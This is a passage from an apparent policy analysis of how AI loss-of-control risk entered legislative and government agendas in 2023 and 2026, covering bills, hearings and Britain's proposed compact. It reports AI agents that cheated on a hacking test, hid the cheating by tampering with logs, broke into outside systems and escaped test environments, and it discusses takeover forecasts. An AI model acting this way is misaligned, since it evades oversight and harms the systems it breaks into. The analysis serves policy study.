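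In a more subtle version, large developers want strict rules because start-ups cannot afford to comply. Fortune (2024) reports that many people suspected this when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for regulation in 2023. The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, made the same complaint about the state bill SB 1047. Altman had recommended licences, yet a year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which did not require them. OpenAI may sincerely have wanted only federal rules, or it may have found regulation more attractive when no bill was close to passing. Either way, its opposition does not suggest that it expected to benefit from SB 1047.

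The first accusation is stronger, but the industry did not keep the subject off California's agenda. The legislature debated the bill for months and passed it by wide margins. Industry opposition may have contributed to the governor's veto, but in Bachrach and Baratz's terms a veto is a decision, not a nondecision. Companies may have had more influence over how people discussed the bill, since the charge of science fiction seems to have put the bill's author on the defensive.

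Companies also seem to care less about which harm a rule addresses than both accusations assume. AB 2930, another Californian bill, would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' impact, which was clearly a concern of ethics researchers. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reports that legislators weakened it at the same stage as SB 1047. Wiener also told Lofgren that a number of the companies that opposed SB 1047 opposed some or all of the bills on present harms. The simplest explanation is that many companies resist costly binding rules of any kind, and that safety and ethics researchers often face the same opponents.

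Lobbying registers could provide a stricter test of whether companies want to keep loss of control off the agenda, but total spending would not be enough. A company's total usually covers many subjects, from tax to copyright, and campaign groups and their donors also spend money to influence legislators. A useful comparison would follow the same companies, investors and campaign groups across SB 1047 and AB 2930 and record what each asked for, how many meetings it held and how much it spent on each bill. The case would be considerably stronger if companies fought SB 1047 much harder than an equally costly bill on discrimination.

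## How sudden events have moved the agenda

AI has twice risen quickly up the political agenda. The first rise followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and two public warnings in the spring of 2023. The second came in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems during tests, a researcher resigned in protest and the head of Anthropic asked the industry to slow down. Governments reacted within months both times. But the European and Californian duties on loss of control took shape in 2025, between the two rises, so binding rules have not closely followed sudden events.

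### 2023: a product, a letter and a sentence

ChatGPT let millions of people, including legislators, see for themselves what language models could do. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" came last in a list that also covered propaganda and lost jobs.

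Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May 2023, partly to speak freely about the risks of AI. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Unlike the pause letter, the statement didn't mention control or ask for a particular policy. That made it easier to sign, but it gave policymakers less to act on.

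Press coverage grew, but in Sweden, as Bruinsma and colleagues found, mostly on short-term risks.

The American response began with a Senate hearing on 16 May, at which Sam Altman of OpenAI recommended licences for the most capable models. In July seven companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House. President Biden's executive order of 30 October listed the ability to evade human control through deception among the dangers that could bring a model under its rules. It also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, which counts as a duty on the four-level scale. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later.

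In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak took up the subject himself. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, an official review of a job he took after leaving office, describes him as "the driving force" behind the Bletchley summit. *Future risks of frontier AI*, a British government paper from around the time of the summit, concentrates on dangers that might emerge later. It treats present risks such as misinformation as very important but leaves them to other publications. Critics who feared that talk of the future would draw attention away from present harms could fairly cite this paper, although a division of labour between publications would explain its focus just as well.

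The most durable result was the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which Britain launched at the summit. It reported having two dozen researchers three months after the launch (AI Safety Institute, 2024). By the Seoul summit in May 2024, it had a technical team of more than 30, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and it evaluated 16 models in its first year. This fits Downs's observation that new bodies tend to be created when public concern peaks. No legislation followed, and Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes that the institute's guidance is not binding.

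No leading laboratory paused, either. Dario Amodei now thinks a pause would have made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about research, but a pause could also have given legislators time, and they needed about two years to write the first lasting duties.

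### 2026: agents, resignations and an essay

The events of 2026 included actual break-ins, with named companies and at least one named victim.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Members of Congress demand action in August |
| 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic discloses four break-ins by its own models during tests | |
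| 8 September | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic and the industry | |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | |
| 14 September | | Congress returns; the Senate's Democratic leader requests a classified briefing |
| 22–23 September | | The British prime minister pledges to seek a global agreement; two American legislators unveil a ban on superintelligence |
| 29–30 September | A campaign group sues OpenAI | AI executives sign a voluntary commitment at the White House; a Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" |
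| Late November | A cyberattack takes services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline | The prime minister calls for human control of AI on 30 November |

The break-in at Hugging Face was larger than the first reports suggested. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a test of hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the Senate that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that effort.

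Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models entered real systems after the company had told them they were in a simulation. Outlets across the political spectrum covered the Hugging Face incident. Jones (2026), in *Rogue AI!*, links to stories from the *New York Times*, Vox, Fox News and the conservative Daily Wire, though these few links don't show how much coverage the incident received.

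Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that improve themselves. More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the American government for regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", as Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

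Amodei's essay lists loss of control first among the risks. It gives two reasons for changing course: AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since the summer, and the agents at Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reported the essay the same day and put the six-month figure in the summary under the headline.

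Amodei proposed three steps, without asking companies to stop training models. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Altman and Musk said within hours that they agreed, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it has begun by giving METR's researchers this access, according to Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026).

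### The Senate hearing

In Congress, responsibility for AI is split among many committees. The hearing took place in the subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which Senator Josh Hawley chairs. *Rogue AI* (2026), the hearing's official page from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, describes the subject as securing the country against "AI agent attacks". The wording presents the agents as attackers, much as a security agency would.

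The main press accounts of the hearing, Liu's and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), show what each senator thought of the subject.

| Senator | Main points |
|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (Republican, chair) | Liability for companies whose agents cause damage |
| Rick Scott (Republican) | Competition with China |
| Joni Ernst (Republican) | Competition with China; uses in policing and defence |
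| Ashley Moody (Republican) | Fraud, harm to children, incident reporting |
| Andy Kim (Democrat) | The weakness of voluntary promises; incidents that nobody reports |
| Gary Peters (Democrat) | The risk of slowing down if China does not |
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Federal testing for risks that include loss of control |
| Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | Doubts about the China argument; whether people can still follow an AI system's reasoning |

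Only Blumenthal explicitly addressed loss of control, through the bill he and Hawley had introduced in 2025. Gallego came close by asking how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form humans could not interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, answered "Minus 12 months," meaning that researchers had already seen it a year earlier.

The witnesses were much more direct. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the senators that "the stakes of misalignment and loss of control will rise" as AI becomes more powerful (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Hobbhahn wanted independent researchers to test models throughout development, with the same access as employees. Amodei had made a very similar proposal 18 days earlier. The hearing covered both topics in Birkland's comparison, relief and prevention, because the chairman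 asked who would pay and the researchers explained how to avoid the next incident.

Hawley's position was "if you break it, you pay for it". He was unsure whether AI would ever threaten humanity with extinction but was deeply worried about cyberattacks. He and Senator Chris Murphy planned an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

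How far this would address loss of control depends on what counts as "reckless". Suppose a developer ignores a warning that its test network is connected to the internet, and an agent escapes the test and shuts down a bank. The developer was probably reckless and would have to pay. If the agent escaped even though the developer had taken every precaution known at the time, the developer might owe nothing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for deaths, serious injuries and damage to critical infrastructure. That would cover the second case as well. Ohm also pointed out that criminal laws on hacking often require proof of intent, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) similarly found no clear answer in existing law.

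A court may act before Congress does. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, which is aimed at hackers. The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. It is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the group won, OpenAI would have an enforceable duty concerning what its agents do.

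### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made human control central to their bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Sanders asked whether anyone wanted a system that could "act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

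Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban the development and deployment of such systems. It would also halt development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could be dissolved.

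Both definitions concern what a system can do, not whether anyone still controls it. An obedient system could therefore be illegal, while a weaker system that had escaped might not count as superintelligent. This choice is defensible if, as some researchers believe, nobody could control a superintelligent system, because a ban that applied only after control was lost would come too late. But the first definition is very broad and may cover current models, which already outperform most people in many fields. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes this objection.

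The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify their own functions (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, and by November Casar was describing a narrower ban on self-improving AI as a priority for the next Congress.

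The trade press presented even this bill partly as a cybersecurity measure. In the IAPP article *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*, White attributed the bill to concern that AI could exploit weaknesses in organisations' systems and breach sensitive data. A compliance officer who read only that article would not learn that the bill's sponsors were worried about humanity losing control.

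Other bills were less sweeping. A bipartisan House bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Ted Lieu, a Democratic co-sponsor, said humans must be able to turn off agents "that go rogue". This duty would directly address control, but it could have the same gap as SB 1047's shutdown duty. Another House bill, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set safety obligations for frontier developers. In the Senate, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft that might require government approval before some launches.

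### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July 2026, spoke about control more plainly than any American leader. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the other committees, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the "tipping point" he feared as the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction, in ways people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling.

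His main source was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), sent by the directors of the institute, which Britain had set up during the first alarm. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Their letter helped to bring about Britain's response to the second alarm.

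Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a Manchester Compact with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

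The compact would not by itself create a legal duty, and a British law is not imminent. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. The United States may not sign the compact. Trump told the UN in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Vice President Vance rejected a "one-world governance structure".

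Britain's plans for cybersecurity are far more concrete than its plans for loss of control. The government promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, ordered a review of every department's defences and scheduled a national action plan for 9 December. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. Burnham had spoken days after the attack on the work and pensions ministry, which he believed AI tools had enabled. If he was right, the attack probably involved misuse of AI rather than loss of control. Two days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Kingdon's theory would predict this pattern, because officials already had remedies for cyberattacks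 but were still looking for one for loss of control.

### How far each response went

| Response | Main subject | Treatment of loss of control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | AI policy in general | Duty to report safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Frontier AI safety | Mention | Not binding |
| Senate hearing, September 2026 | Liability, cyberattacks, China | Mention, mostly by witnesses | Imposed nothing |
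| White House commitment, September 2026 | Companies' responsibility for safety | No duty | "Morally binding", in Trump's words |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by agents | Proposed liability for some of its effects | Planned |
| House shutdown bill | Ability to stop powerful systems | Proposed duty | A bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence | Definition of the dangerous system and a proposed duty | A bill |
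| Burnham's remarks and the Manchester Compact | Human control of AI | Mention | A proposal to the G20 |

By this measure, the first alarm led to more in its first year than the second has in its first five months. The comparison is unfair to the second, though, because the bills that followed it propose much stronger duties than anything American legislators put forward in 2023, and some could still pass.

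### The case against the new attention

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, told a conference on 16 September that "the hoax is promoting this idea that humanity is going to be extinct". He thought the media kept claiming that AI would end civilisation very soon, and said existing rules already made companies responsible for harmful tools. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

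Sacks's criticism applies to some of the rhetoric, but much of the concern in Congress did not depend on the risk of extinction. Hawley also doubted that risk, and still wanted to know who was responsible when hundreds of agents broke into a company. The lawsuit will test whether existing law makes OpenAI responsible.

Republican leaders in the House objected more to the remedies. Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Brett Guthrie, who chairs the committee that would handle a House bill, called it extremely naive to expect China to copy American restraint. Gallego answered at the hearing that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, was unlikely to let rogue agents loose in its economy. He may be right, but China could strictly control its agents at home and still develop them quickly, so his reply doesn't fully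 answer Guthrie's concern.

The more practical sceptics think attention should go to ordinary security. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told the Senate about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the utility's control network and tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Lorica, who thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low, doubts that anyone can define self-improvement well enough to ban it, and asks whether a coding agent that improves a training program would count. Lorica prefers secure test environments, monitoring and incident reports, and notes that OpenAI paused some training in September after an internal model exploited a network fault to gain limited internet access.

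These measures would help against both criminals and escaping agents, and officials could adopt them without settling the argument about extinction. But they may not be enough against systems that try to defeat them. The agents in OpenAI's test tampered with logs, which security teams normally use to find out what happened.

If Amodei is right, a swarm of agents able to take over the internet should be possible between March and September 2027. Both sides can check this forecast, because tests could show whether agents had become anywhere near capable enough by then. The absence of an attack would not prove him wrong, since companies may have improved their precautions.

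### Why before and after is a weak comparison

Observers disagree about what caused the 2026 alarm. The AFP report that eNCA carried credits Coxon's resignation. Liu mainly blames the break-in, Amodei cites both the break-in and the faster pace of AI research, and Burnham spoke after both an expert letter and a cyberattack. If the break-in mattered most, officials needed a shock, but if the institute's letter did, they were following expert advice, as those who think it was reasonable to rank loss of control low would expect.

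The dates help a little in separating the effects of these events. Members of Congress were demanding action in August, before Coxon resigned or Amodei published the essay, so the break-in had some effect of its own. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham first promised to use the G20 presidency for a global AI agreement on 22 September. His interest therefore began before the attack on the pensions ministry two months later, though the attack may have made him more urgent.

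Attention was also rising before the break-in. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in 2025, and American officials held their workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. Comparing June with October would therefore overstate the break-in's effect.

The American midterm elections on 3 November gave candidates a reason to talk about a subject in the news, but the House had only four legislative days left when Congress returned, so the shortage of laws is weak evidence of what members wanted. The elections cannot explain Burnham's remarks, but as a new prime minister about to chair the G20, he had his own reasons to choose a major subject.

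The findings also depend on the period covered. A count that stopped at the end of 2023 would include an American duty that soon disappeared and miss two later duties that lasted. The influence of texts from 2023 is visible in the AI Act's preamble and the analysis of SB 1047, so the first alarm contributed to the later duties, though it is not known how much.

Attention had not faded by early December 2026, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). But loss of control was in the Bletchley Declaration and absent from the Paris one 15 months later. Fifteen months after the September Senate hearing will be the end of December 2027, a few weeks after the G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester.
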